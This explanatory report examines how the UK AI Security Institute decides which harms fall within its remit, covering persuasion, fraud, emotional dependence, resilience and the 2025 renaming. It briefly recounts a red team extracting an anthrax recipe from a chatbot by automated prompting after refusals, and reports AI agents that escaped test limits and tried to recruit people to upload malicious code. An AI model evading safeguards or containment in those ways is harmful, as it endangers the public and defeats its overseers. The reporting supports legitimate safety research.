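# Persuasion, fraud, emotional dependence and societal resilience in the remits of government AI institutes

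## Catastrophic risk, everyday harm and the cases in between

A government AI institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models, researches the risks they pose and advises ministers on the results. The United Kingdom opened the first in November 2023. The United States, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar bodies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The British institute is best known for its work on weapons and cyberattacks. Its researchers also study whether chatbots can shift political opinions, whether AI helps fraudsters, why some users grow attached to chatbots, and how well society would cope if AI were very widely used. These subjects fit less obviously within the institute's remit than weapons and cyberattacks do.

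The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the government reorganised its ministries and moved responsibility for it to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. AISI is a research body, not a regulator. Under its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), it does not set regulation or certify any system as "safe", and it has no responsibility for release decisions. Its researchers can report a danger they find in a model to the developer and to ministers, but they cannot keep the model off the market.

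The UK government launched AISI on 2 November 2023, as the first AI Safety Summit ended at Bletchley Park. Its announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, gave the institute the task of exploring "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI.

A public body's remit is the range of questions that a government sets it up, funds it and permits it to work on, and the launch statement left almost nothing out of AISI's. The main limit was on the technology. AISI studies frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, translate a letter and answer a question about chemistry. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, counted the models behind ChatGPT and Claude as frontier AI but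 excluded AlphaFold, a powerful system that does little besides predict the shapes of proteins. The boundary is not sharp, since the founding document acknowledges that the term is contested and also includes narrow systems where their potential for harm is high.

### Two clear cases

In May 2026 a reporter watched four AISI staff try to get a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax. They asked for the ingredients in several ways, and it refused. They then used their own program to send the chatbot thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with a step-by-step recipe. The staff are a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. The New York Times reported that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

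A red team that gets a recipe for a biological weapon from a model has shown only that the model's safeguards can fail. An attacker would still have to obtain the organism, grow it, keep it alive and spread it. But if a model enabled an attacker to complete these steps, thousands of people might die within days. This is a catastrophic risk, meaning the possibility of very severe harm to very many people, usually through one event or a fast chain of events.

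An employer might use software to rank job applications. If the developer trains it on past decisions by managers who favoured men, the software can rank women lower even though it contains no rule about sex. It learns to favour whatever went along with success in the old applications, perhaps certain hobbies or an unbroken work history. Each woman rejected this way loses a chance at a job and will probably never learn why. This is an everyday harm, meaning one that already occurs, affects people one at a time and is usually dealt with through ordinary law and services.

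Four properties separate the two cases.

The most obvious difference between catastrophic and everyday harm is severity per event. One successful attack with a pathogen could kill a great many people, whereas one biased ranking denies one applicant an interview. These cases lie near opposite ends of a scale, and there is no agreed number of deaths at which a harm becomes catastrophic.

The number of people affected does not reliably separate catastrophic risks from everyday harms. If enough employers buy the same biased hiring tool, it may wrong more people in a year than a biological attack would injure. The attack differs because it injures people all at once, faster than hospitals and governments can respond. Biased rankings accumulate gradually, so a court or a journalist has time to notice the pattern and stop it.

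Capability coupling is the degree to which a harm grows as AI models become more capable, rather than more widely used. One can judge it by imagining the same number of users with a better model. The danger from biological weapons rises steeply, because a weak model gives an attacker nothing beyond what a library offers, while a strong one might replace years of training. The harm from the hiring tool may change very little, because crude software can already discriminate and the harm grows mainly as more employers install it. Where coupling is weak, an institute that specialises in the newest models will learn little about the harm by testing them.

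Finally, another public body may already handle the harm. In Britain, a rejected job applicant can bring a claim under the Equality Act 2010 to an employment tribunal, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate the employer. Specialists in defence and intelligence already work on biological weapons, but they had no programme for testing commercial chatbots until the government created one. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that only government could fill this gap, because tests involving national security require very sensitive knowledge.

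These four properties partly overlap with the criteria AISI uses to choose its research. A harm's properties can also change over time. A new law can make an institution responsible for an everyday harm, and a new model can make a harm that once had little to do with frontier AI more closely tied to it.

### Four harms that fit neither category

A boundary harm has some features of catastrophic risk and some of everyday harm, so a remit defined by either category leaves unclear whether the harm is covered. AISI's founding document, for example, lists persuasion in two of its four areas for early tests. It appears under "dual-use capabilities" that a malicious person could exploit, alongside biology and cybercrime, and under "societal impacts", alongside privacy and biased outputs.

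Mass persuasion is the use of AI to change what large numbers of people think or do. A single conversation with a chatbot does little damage, but one system can hold millions at once. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* warns that manipulation on that scale could create social instability.

Criminals use AI for fraud and other crimes, from writing scam messages in flawless English to cloning voices for phone calls. Victims usually lose money one at a time, and police dealt with fraud long before chatbots existed. AISI wants to measure uplift, which is how much better someone does a task with an AI model than with the tools they had before, such as internet search. It acknowledges in its agenda that it is uncertain which crimes AI will expand most.

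Emotional dependence is attachment to an AI system strong enough that losing access causes distress, or that the user continues despite harm or falling enjoyment. AISI's stated interest is the narrower concern that a one-sided bond with a chatbot can leave the user open to manipulation, which ties the subject to persuasion. Dependence otherwise looks like a matter for doctors and families.

Societal resilience is the capacity of people, institutions and infrastructure to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. It differs from persuasion, fraud and emotional dependence in that the harm lies in its absence. The research agenda's examples include people relying too heavily on AI, markets that become unstable when many AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) interact, and faults in essential services that have AI built into their core systems.

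The table sets these four beside the two clear cases.

| Harm | Severity per event | People affected | Capability coupling | Does another public body handle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI help with a biological weapon | Very high | Very many at once | Strong | Not the testing of models |
| Biased hiring tool | Low to moderate | Many, one at a time | Weak | Yes |
| Mass persuasion | Low per conversation; high if it decides an election | Possibly a whole electorate | Uncertain | In part |
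| Fraud and other crime | Usually one victim's loss | Many, mostly one at a time | Varies by crime | Yes |
| Emotional dependence | Usually low, sometimes grave | Many, one at a time | Uncertain | In part |
| Weak societal resilience | High if an essential service fails | Possibly a whole population | Mixed; wide use matters too | Many bodies, each in part |

Most of these entries are rough judgements, and none of the boundary harms matches either clear case in every respect. Fraud comes closest to the hiring tool. Weak resilience comes closest to the weapon in scale, but much of it depends on how widely people use AI, regardless of how good the newest model is.

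The last column is based on how Britain currently divides the work. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the culture and media department now brings together policy on online safety, misinformation and disinformation, while the Public Sector Fraud Authority, which deals with fraud against the state, has moved to the Department for Work and Pensions. But a department responsible for disinformation policy does not necessarily have engineers who can examine a model before its release, so a "yes" in that column may mean only that a department will deal with the consequences.

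The column on capability coupling is the shakiest, and reasoning from an armchair will not fill it in. It takes experiments.

### What a randomised controlled trial is

Much of the best evidence on how AI affects people comes from randomised controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assign people to conditions so that they can attribute differences in outcome to the condition. Medical researchers use the same method to test drugs, and it needs little change to study chatbots.

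Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI model helps beginners with a task that a hacker would need to perform. They recruit several hundred beginners and randomly assign each to one of two groups. One group may use the AI model and the internet, while the control group has only the internet. Everyone attempts the same task under the same time limit, and the researchers compare the groups' average scores. If the AI group does better by more than chance would explain, the model provided uplift. AISI's research agenda describes plans for similar comparisons between people with AI models and people with only the internet.

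Deciding by coin toss who receives a chatbot lets researchers test whether it makes people lonely. If a survey finds that heavy users of chatbots are lonelier than other people, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may be more likely to seek one out. Researchers cannot tell from the survey which explanation is right. When chance decides who receives the chatbot, the two groups start out about equally lonely on average, so a clear gap at the end must come from the chatbot or from luck. Statisticians can calculate how likely luck is to produce a gap of that size.

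The method has limits that matter especially for boundary harms. Trials usually last minutes or weeks, while dependence may take months to form. An average can hide serious harm to a few people. Researchers cannot ethically cause volunteers to lose their savings, so trials on crime have to use stand-in tasks, and readers must judge how closely those tasks resemble the real thing. Trials can show how a chatbot affects participants, but not whether society could absorb the same effect across millions of users.

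### What follows from a place in the remit

How harms are categorised matters in practice because staff, money, access to models and political support go to the harms within an institute's remit.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, priority use of publicly funded supercomputers and over £15 million to give out in grants. That is generous for the field. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million this year, according to The New York Times. But AISI is still a small organisation. It pays up to £145,000 outside its senior ranks, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there, so it cannot simply hire another fifty people when a new subject comes up. An expert on pathogens could also contribute little to a study of loneliness, so each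 harm that ministers add to the remit needs its own specialists, paid from the same budget.

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue that AISI should help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems. They say this would need "a conscious political decision" to widen its mandate. But they also warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, and advise it not to fund research or run AI projects for the public sector.

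AISI has less control over its access to models than over any other resource, because it has no legal power to demand them and relies on developers to share them voluntarily before release. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The aim was to make sure that US systems were secure first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days and conclude that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

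An interruption of that sort hurts some lines of research more than others. To warn of a model that could help build a weapon, AISI needs access before the public has it. Under the founding document, some of the testing for societal harms was expected to come after release and to draw on usage data and incident reports. Researchers who study emotional dependence can recruit volunteers to talk to a chatbot that is already on sale, but they lack the developer's records of how millions of customers behave. A company that welcomes free help in finding security holes may be less willing to share them for a study of whether its product is hard to stop using.

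Political support currently leans towards the catastrophic end. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he had just received de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), signed by AISI's two directors, and he read out two passages. The MP Liam Byrne published a transcript as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), in which both passages concern the speed of AI development, including AI's part in building its own successors, and the possibility that capabilities will outrun human control. Burnham called AISI "a global asset" and set out four principles for international talks, the first of which is control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a package of measures from the previous month, has a similar emphasis on cyber defence,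 autonomous agents, and serious incidents that might spread faster than governments are used to handling. Work on fraud or emotional dependence has to compete for posts and ministers' time with subjects the Prime Minister raises himself.

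## The tests the UK institute uses to admit or exclude a harm

AISI picks its own research topics within limits set by ministers, who ruled out two subjects when they renamed the institute in February 2025. It explained its choices in its research agenda of May 2025, a post by its Societal Resilience team that summer, and a report on AI trends that December. The wording differs between the three, and none gives a threshold, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money, above which a harm qualifies.

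### Severity, advanced capabilities and a role for government

The AI Security Institute says in its research agenda that it looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. It also looks for risks that the most advanced AI capabilities particularly worsen, and for problems that a government-backed research organisation is best placed to solve.

AISI calls these criteria "factors" and introduces them with the word "including", so it can weigh other things as well, and it does not say that a harm must satisfy all of them. It also words the severity criterion in two ways. In describing its general approach, it refers to risks that may cause severe and widespread harm *or* threaten national security, but in explaining how it chose its research domains, it replaces "or" with *and*. Fraudsters take money from very large numbers of people, so it is fair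 to call the harm severe and widespread, but a scam that empties a pensioner's savings account does not threaten the state. Fraud therefore meets the "or" version, but meets the "and" version only if national security includes protecting citizens from ordinary crime. AISI does study fraud, so either it follows the "or" version or it takes a broad view of national security.

The "severe and widespread" test is also hard to apply to a harm that is severe for a few people and mild for many. Attachment to a chatbot may push a handful of users towards self-harm, while most of the others lose no more than some evenings to it. Whether this meets the test depends on whether AISI looks at the worst cases or adds up the harm across all users, and AISI does not say which it does.

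To apply the capability criterion, researchers need a baseline to compare the model with. For crime, AISI's researchers look for help beyond what the internet already offers, including the dark web, which people can reach only with special software.

The criterion about government concerns the remedy more than the harm. A grave harm that better models may make much worse can still fail it if the remedy is a court ruling or a new tax, which a research organisation cannot deliver. A harm also does not meet the criterion just because only the state can act on it, since AISI is one of the smaller parts of the state.

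AISI used these criteria to arrive at six domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science (mainly chemistry and biology that can serve both medicine and weapons), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. It says the list may change as it gathers views on the severity and prevalence of new risks. In May 2025 it was exploring another area, AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Outsiders cannot fully check how AISI applies its criteria, because it keeps some of its methods and objectives secret and does not detail its dual-use science work in the agenda.

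### Feasibility and capability coupling

The Societal Resilience team monitors how people and organisations use frontier AI and reports the risks to government. In the AI Security Institute's summer 2025 post *Navigating the uncharted*, the team argues that the greatest risks of a new technology usually come from how people deploy and adopt it, rather than from the technology itself. This differs from the agenda's focus on the most advanced capabilities, so the team uses different criteria. Current or near-term frontier systems must enable the risk, and the harm must be serious, but it need not be widespread or grow worse with each better model.

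The UK institute adds its own condition that it must believe it can feasibly track, monitor and mitigate the harm. It chose four priorities on this basis, including emotional dependence and fraud.

A feasibility test makes sense for a small team, which would waste money on a harm it could neither measure nor reduce. But the test favours harms that leave records. Victims of fraud complain to banks and police, so researchers can count the complaints. If doctors slowly lose the ability to diagnose without AI, nobody files a report, and the loss may go unnoticed until the AI system fails. The test would rank this loss below fraud even if it were more dangerous.

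In December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a stricter test for which societal harms to include. The test appears in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which brings together two years of evaluations of more than 30 models. The report's chapter on society covers only impacts "closely coupled with capability progress", which it contrasts with "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". The impacts it covers are political persuasion, emotional dependence, and the use of AI in critical infrastructure.

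For persuasion, AISI directly tested whether the effect grows with model scale. Its researchers had people discuss political issues with models of different sizes and plotted the change in their attitudes against the computing power used to train each model. Larger models changed attitudes more. For emotional dependence, the chapter reports a survey of how many people use AI for emotional purposes and counts of distressed posts on a forum when a companion service went down. For infrastructure, AISI counted newly published software tools that let AI agents take financial actions, and found that a growing share gave agents more autonomy.

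The figures on dependence and infrastructure could rise simply because more people used the same models. Developers plausibly build such tools because models have become good enough to use them, and people plausibly grow more attached to chatbots that converse better, but AISI tests neither link in the report. It presents three subjects as closely coupled with capability but demonstrates this only for persuasion.

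AISI does not explain what it means by "diffuse". Environmental effects are an awkward example because they are in one sense closely tied to capability. AISI itself names growth in computing power as one of the main causes of AI progress, and more computing takes more electricity. But researchers could not find out how much electricity a developer used to train a model by red-teaming it. They would need the developer's electricity bill. The coupling test makes more sense as a question about method, namely whether researchers could learn anything about the harm by examining a model. On that reading, AISI has a good reason to leave environmental damage to others, and it has done so consistently, since neither the research agenda nor the resilience team's post lists it.

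### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to that day's UK government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, on ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

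Ten days later Kyle explained the change to Parliament twice, with a slightly different emphasis each time. In the written statement *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities staff had "always focussed on", and that their work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) repeated the firmer wording of the press release and added that the change matched "public expectations" of such an institute. He cited no survey or consultation. He also told her that he had instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed, which shows how directly a minister can shape its work.

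Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that researches AI and society, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had removed bias from AISI's scope. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes him as saying it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms "if not in AISI". He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that neglecting the problem could turn the public against AI.

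Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact raised a different objection, telling reporters that security and transparency reinforce each other, and that if government stopped asking what data developers use to train their models, the largest internet platforms would decide the matter themselves. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticised the turn towards defence in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, arguing that frontier models have their own security weaknesses and can endanger the national security bodies that adopt them.

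Kyle had already said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards* reported that his department went further in its answer to Full Fact, saying that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute".

The record partly supports the department. *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's list of its posts since early 2024, has no title from before the renaming that mentions bias. But the government had named bias at the institute's launch, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had planned early tests for biased outputs. Ministers withdrew a commitment on which AISI had published little, so the loss is smaller than Birtwistle's words suggest. Birtwistle also asked who would do the work instead. Kyle's answer was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which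 supports the development of remedies for bias, and the department's work on AI assurance, the checking of AI systems before and during use. He did not say that anyone would test frontier models for bias before release.

His assurance that the work would not change is harder to defend, since he announced a new team in the same press release. Three months later AISI described societal resilience as a new activity for 2025 and kept human influence on its list. Despite the emphasis on security, AISI was studying more societal harms at the end of 2025 than at the start.

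The inclusion of child sexual abuse material shows how much of the remit was a political choice. The harm to each child is terrible, and few would object to public money for preventing it, but on AISI's other criteria the case for studying it there is weaker. Ministers were already making it illegal to own AI tools optimised to produce such images, and these specialised tools need not be frontier models. The police and the Home Office also have long experience of the crime. Biased hiring need not involve advanced technology either, and other bodies handle it too, but ministers excluded bias from the remit while including abuse images as a security matter.

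Their other exclusion, freedom of speech, comes close to AISI's work. The institute studies how chatbots change political opinions, and in September 2025 it published research on whether chatbots inform or misinform voters. AISI can measure how a conversation changes someone's beliefs without taking a view on what people should be allowed to say. If it advised developers to stop their models from arguing for a political party, it would be much nearer to the subject Kyle told it to leave alone.

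### The criteria applied to biological weapons

A successful biological attack would cause severe and widespread harm and threaten national security, so it meets the severity criterion whether that criterion is read with "or" or "and".

There is also good evidence that frontier models make the danger worse. In one experiment, the AI Security Institute asked people with no scientific background to write a protocol, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for producing live virus. Some could use frontier models and others had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with AI, with a margin of uncertainty from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds differ from chances, so if one in five people in the internet group had succeeded, for example, slightly more than half of the AI group would have.

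The experiment shows uplift, but showing capability coupling requires comparing older models with newer ones. AISI compared them on a set of difficult open questions about biology, on which biology PhDs scored about 40%. Models did worse than these experts in 2022 and first overtook them in 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI had some of these tried in a laboratory to check its scoring.

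Government has an obvious role because the work requires secret knowledge about weapons. Kyle told Onwurah in a letter that AISI works on this with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence.

Feasibility is harder to judge because researchers cannot count attacks that have not happened. Instead, they track the skills an attacker would want from a model. They can also test remedies. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on open-weight protein models, which anyone can download. Developers had left dangerous material out of the models' training data. The institute found this remedy effective and selective, but said the protection might not survive further training.

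The case therefore easily meets the criteria. This does depend on a judgement about the later steps of an attack, and AISI's report does not estimate how likely someone with a good protocol would be to complete them. But AISI asks only whether a risk has the *potential* for severe and widespread harm, and even a small probability is enough for an event that could kill thousands.

### The criteria applied to biased hiring tools

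A biased hiring tool does not threaten national security. Each rejected applicant suffers limited harm, but the total in lost jobs and wages across an economy could still count as severe. AISI has not said whether it adds up harm in this way, so the severity criterion alone does not determine whether it would exclude the harm from such a tool.

The case for including discrimination is weak on capability, since even crude software can discriminate. An employer might now use a frontier model to read applications, and a newer model could be more or less fair than an older one. But AISI has published no evidence that the harm grows as models improve.

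The case is weakest on the role of government research. A peer asked whether AISI would gain regulatory powers, and a minister replied in October 2025 that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, listing equality law among the rules that already apply (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). In May 2026 Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, described to the Commons a similar division of labour, in which AISI builds expertise inside government, private firms check AI systems, and regulators deal with how people use them (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*).

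Bias in hiring tools would easily pass the feasibility test. A researcher can submit the same application under a man's name and a woman's name and compare the scores. AISI could probably automate this comparison and run it thousands of times on every leading model in an afternoon. That ease is the best argument for letting AISI do the testing, whichever body then deals with the results.

Even so, the published criteria exclude the hiring tool, and AISI could have left it alone without any instruction from Kyle. His exclusion matters more in harder cases. The resilience team wants to monitor the use of AI in education, healthcare and justice. If prisons began to use a frontier model to advise on whom to release, it might rate one ethnic group as more dangerous than their records justified. AISI could treat that as an unreliable output in a critical sector, which is among the risks it wants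 to follow, or it could call it bias and decline to look. The criteria do not settle which description to use. Kyle's wording may allow some work on such cases, since a body that does not "focus" on bias may still come across it, but a cautious manager would probably choose another project.

### The criteria applied to job losses

If AI put millions of people out of work within a few years, the harm would be widespread, and severe for many of them. Whether it would threaten national security depends on what followed, such as a collapse in tax revenue or serious unrest. If the severity criterion should be read with "or", the harm would meet it even without a threat to national security.

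Whether job losses meet the capability coupling test is arguable. A company can replace its accountants only with a model that can do accounts, so the number of jobs at risk should grow as models improve. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) takes this approach, concentrating on systems that could match or exceed human performance at a growing range of tasks. But the number of people who lose their jobs also depends on how quickly firms adopt AI, whether lower prices bring in more customers, what employment law allows, and whether workers can move to other jobs, so knowing what a model can do is not enough to predict unemployment. This is presumably what AISI means when it calls economic effects diffuse.

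The AI Security Institute (AISI) has not been consistent about AI's economic effects. Its research agenda lists threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market among the large-scale risks AISI plans to model. The resilience team also wants to monitor the labour market, though this is not one of its four priorities. The Trends Report then sets economic effects aside. Two months later, AISI's *AI and the future of work* described a pilot study of how much AI models raise productivity on common workplace tasks, designed for a representative sample of the British workforce. AISI had also interviewed experts in late 2025 about the obstacles to AI that could automate most mental work.

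Most of this can be reconciled, because AISI is well equipped to test what models can do but has no special skill in predicting employment. A trial can measure whether a worker finishes a task faster with a better model, much as trials on biology protocols measure capability, but whether the employer then dismisses the worker is a question about the economy. However, AISI's plan to model threats to economic stability goes beyond what trials on single tasks can support, and it has not said whether it dropped that plan or simply left the subject out of one report.

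The government has made another body, the AI and Future of Work Unit, responsible for AI's effects on jobs. The government set it up partly to fill gaps in the evidence on the labour market, and AISI carried out its productivity study alongside the unit. Other departments are responsible for the remedies for mass unemployment, such as retraining and benefits. Job losses are therefore at the edge of AISI's remit mostly because of how the government has divided the work. They have a stronger claim to inclusion than emotional dependence does on grounds of severity, and an arguable claim on grounds of capability.

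### Revisions up to December 2026

AISI does not appear to have replaced its criteria. Its list of publications, which runs to 26 October 2026, contains only one research agenda, from May 2025, and its website still linked to an agenda at the end of November. AISI does not keep the site fully up to date, however, which weakens this evidence. The page for the letter from de Zoete and Burnikell still places the institute in the science department, four months after the government moved it, while its page on the main government website correctly lists it under the Cabinet Office. The mission on the government page is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (Clark, 2025), a ministerial answer from July 2025, described the institute's purpose in almost the same words.

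Ministers have not announced a change of remit either, but they have changed what they talk about. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in September about several incidents in which AI agents had escaped their limits during tests, including one in AISI's own testing. He said the institute existed to understand the most advanced systems and their risks, to help developers strengthen security and alignment before release, and to give government independent evidence. He did not mention fraud, emotional dependence or the persuasion of voters. But he did say that some of the agents had tried to get real people to help them, for example by uploading malicious code. An agent that can persuade people to help it is harder to contain, so AISI could justify research on manipulation as part of its work on loss of control, even if ministers lost interest in elections.

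In a speech at Imperial College London the following month, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) discussed jobs and "new social harms", but as matters for the government as a whole. He cited bans on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent and on social media for under-16s, and said he was working on such harms with the Secretary of State, Lisa Nandy. He gave AISI a significant role in shaping technical standards. The Cabinet Office announced the same day that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

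AISI's directors have put the same risks first. In their November letter, they warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The institute's published work has moved in this direction too. In the first half of 2026 it released a method for measuring how AI helps with fraud, a study of which tasks people give to AI agents, and two pieces on human influence, the later on 8 June. Judging by their titles and summaries, none of the 18 posts that followed, up to 26 October, is mainly about persuasion, fraud, emotional dependence or societal resilience. Most are about cyberattacks, agent behaviour or testing methods. Four and a half months is a short time in research,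 and the institute may have unpublished studies under way. But because it treats its criteria as factors to weigh, it can move staff from one harm to another without rewriting the criteria.

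## Mass persuasion

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studies persuasion mainly because large-scale manipulation could cause social instability. In its December 2025 post *How do AI models persuade?*, AISI acknowledges that there is little evidence of people using chatbots maliciously to persuade at scale, but says that this may change as the technology advances. It wants to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive before it recommends safeguards.

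A second concern is autonomy, meaning people's ability to make up their own minds. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot that produces dozens of factual claims in 15 minutes, because each claim is a reason people could in principle check, but hardly anyone would have time to do so.

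AISI has studied mass persuasion extensively. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, AISI researcher Gausen counts nearly 100,000 participants across the team's experiments, which also cover deception and companionship.

### How a persuasive effect is calculated

In a typical AISI experiment, each participant rates their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them either to a chatbot with instructions to win them over or to a control group. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings:

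persuasive effect = average final rating with persuasion − average final rating in the control group

In a hypothetical study where people who spoke to the persuasive chatbot finish at 62 on average and the control group at 52, the effect is 10 percentage points.

A simple comparison of each person's ratings before and after the conversation would include changes that people sometimes make just because they have had longer to think. These changes also occur in the control group, so the subtraction removes them. In the later experiments, the control group also chats with an AI model, but about a non-political subject, so that the measured effect excludes any effect of chatting itself. Researchers still use the first ratings to adjust for chance differences between the groups at the start.

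An effect of 10 points is an average, so everyone may have moved by 10 points, or one person in five by 50 and the rest not at all. The effect also does not mean that 10% of people changed sides, since someone who moves from 20 to 30 still disagrees with the statement.

### Measuring persuasion without judging speech

This calculation is politically neutral. A chatbot that moves people 10 points towards higher taxes scores the same as one that moves them 10 points towards lower taxes. AISI can therefore compare models without saying which policy is right or who may argue for it. This allows it to study political persuasion even though ministers told it not to focus on freedom of speech.

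This separation of measurement from judgement works well for the size of an effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), the institute's largest persuasion study, used a politically balanced set of 707 issues, so its results do not depend on whether chatbots argue better for the left or the right.

Accuracy is more difficult to judge. The same researchers used an AI model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. They compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. In another study, AISI classified statements about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines as true or as misinformation. In both cases, researchers working for the government decided which political claims were false. They did so only to score an experiment and did not restrict anyone's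 speech, but people who distrust official fact-checking could reasonably object.

The institute's petition experiments come even closer to taking part in politics. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots urged participants to sign real petitions run by British campaign groups. One called for asylum seekers to be allowed to work, and another opposed facial recognition. People who agreed to sign entered their real names and email addresses on the petition website, and the researchers debriefed them afterwards. Judging by the sample sizes and effects, the campaigns gained roughly 2,400 signatures they would not otherwise have had. That is a small number spread over ten petitions, and it is hard to measure political action without asking people to act. But a government institute did not balance the two sides,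 and some of the petitions challenged government policy.

The separation is weakest for remedies. A developer can leave dangerous biology out of a model's training data without much loss to ordinary users. There is no comparable material to remove for persuasion, because chatbots persuade mainly by giving facts and arguments, which voters also want from a good source. To make a model less persuasive, a developer would have to make it less informative or stop it from arguing for certain positions, which would limit what users could get help saying. Some AI companies and the European Union have thresholds for manipulation, and a developer whose model crosses one faces the same problem.

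AISI has found at least one precaution that does not restrict anybody's speech. It withholds most transcripts from its experiments, partly because they contain personal data and partly because transcripts that record how far each person's opinion moved could help someone train a more persuasive model.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In the *Science* study, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models, which ranged from small open models to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, two of the most advanced of early 2025. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. Talking to a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message written by a model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained.

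To isolate the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues gave a range of open models the same training in conversation. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model added 1.83 points to its persuasive effect. Among models that AI companies had tuned by their own methods, the estimated gain was 0.32 points, with an uncertainty range from −1.18 to 1.85, so size may have made no difference. The AI Security Institute says in its Trends Report that persuasiveness increases with scale in both groups, but the study firmly supports this only for the models that received identical training.

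Post-training made more difference. In post-training, developers take a model that has learned from a huge body of text and train it further, which shapes how it answers. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believed the two were the same size. They predicted a gain of only 3.19 points from a model built with a hundred times the computing power of the largest then available.

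The researchers also trained models to persuade. They used more than 56,000 conversations to teach a version of GPT-4o to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. A second model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August version of GPT-4o. It added only 0.63 points on average to models that companies had already tuned.

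The researchers concluded from this that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. That is plausible, but the small model relied on a version of GPT-4o to choose its replies. Copying the method would require a capable model to make that choice and a large set of conversations with measured effects. Capable models are easy to get, because open models trailed the best closed ones by only four to eight months when the institute published its Trends Report. The conversations are harder to obtain, which is a good reason for AISI to keep its own private.

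Since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy used Facebook data to profile voters, many people have feared messages tailored to individuals. The researchers gave models information about participants' existing views and, in some conditions, their age, gender and party. Personalisation increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 points on average and never by more than one point.

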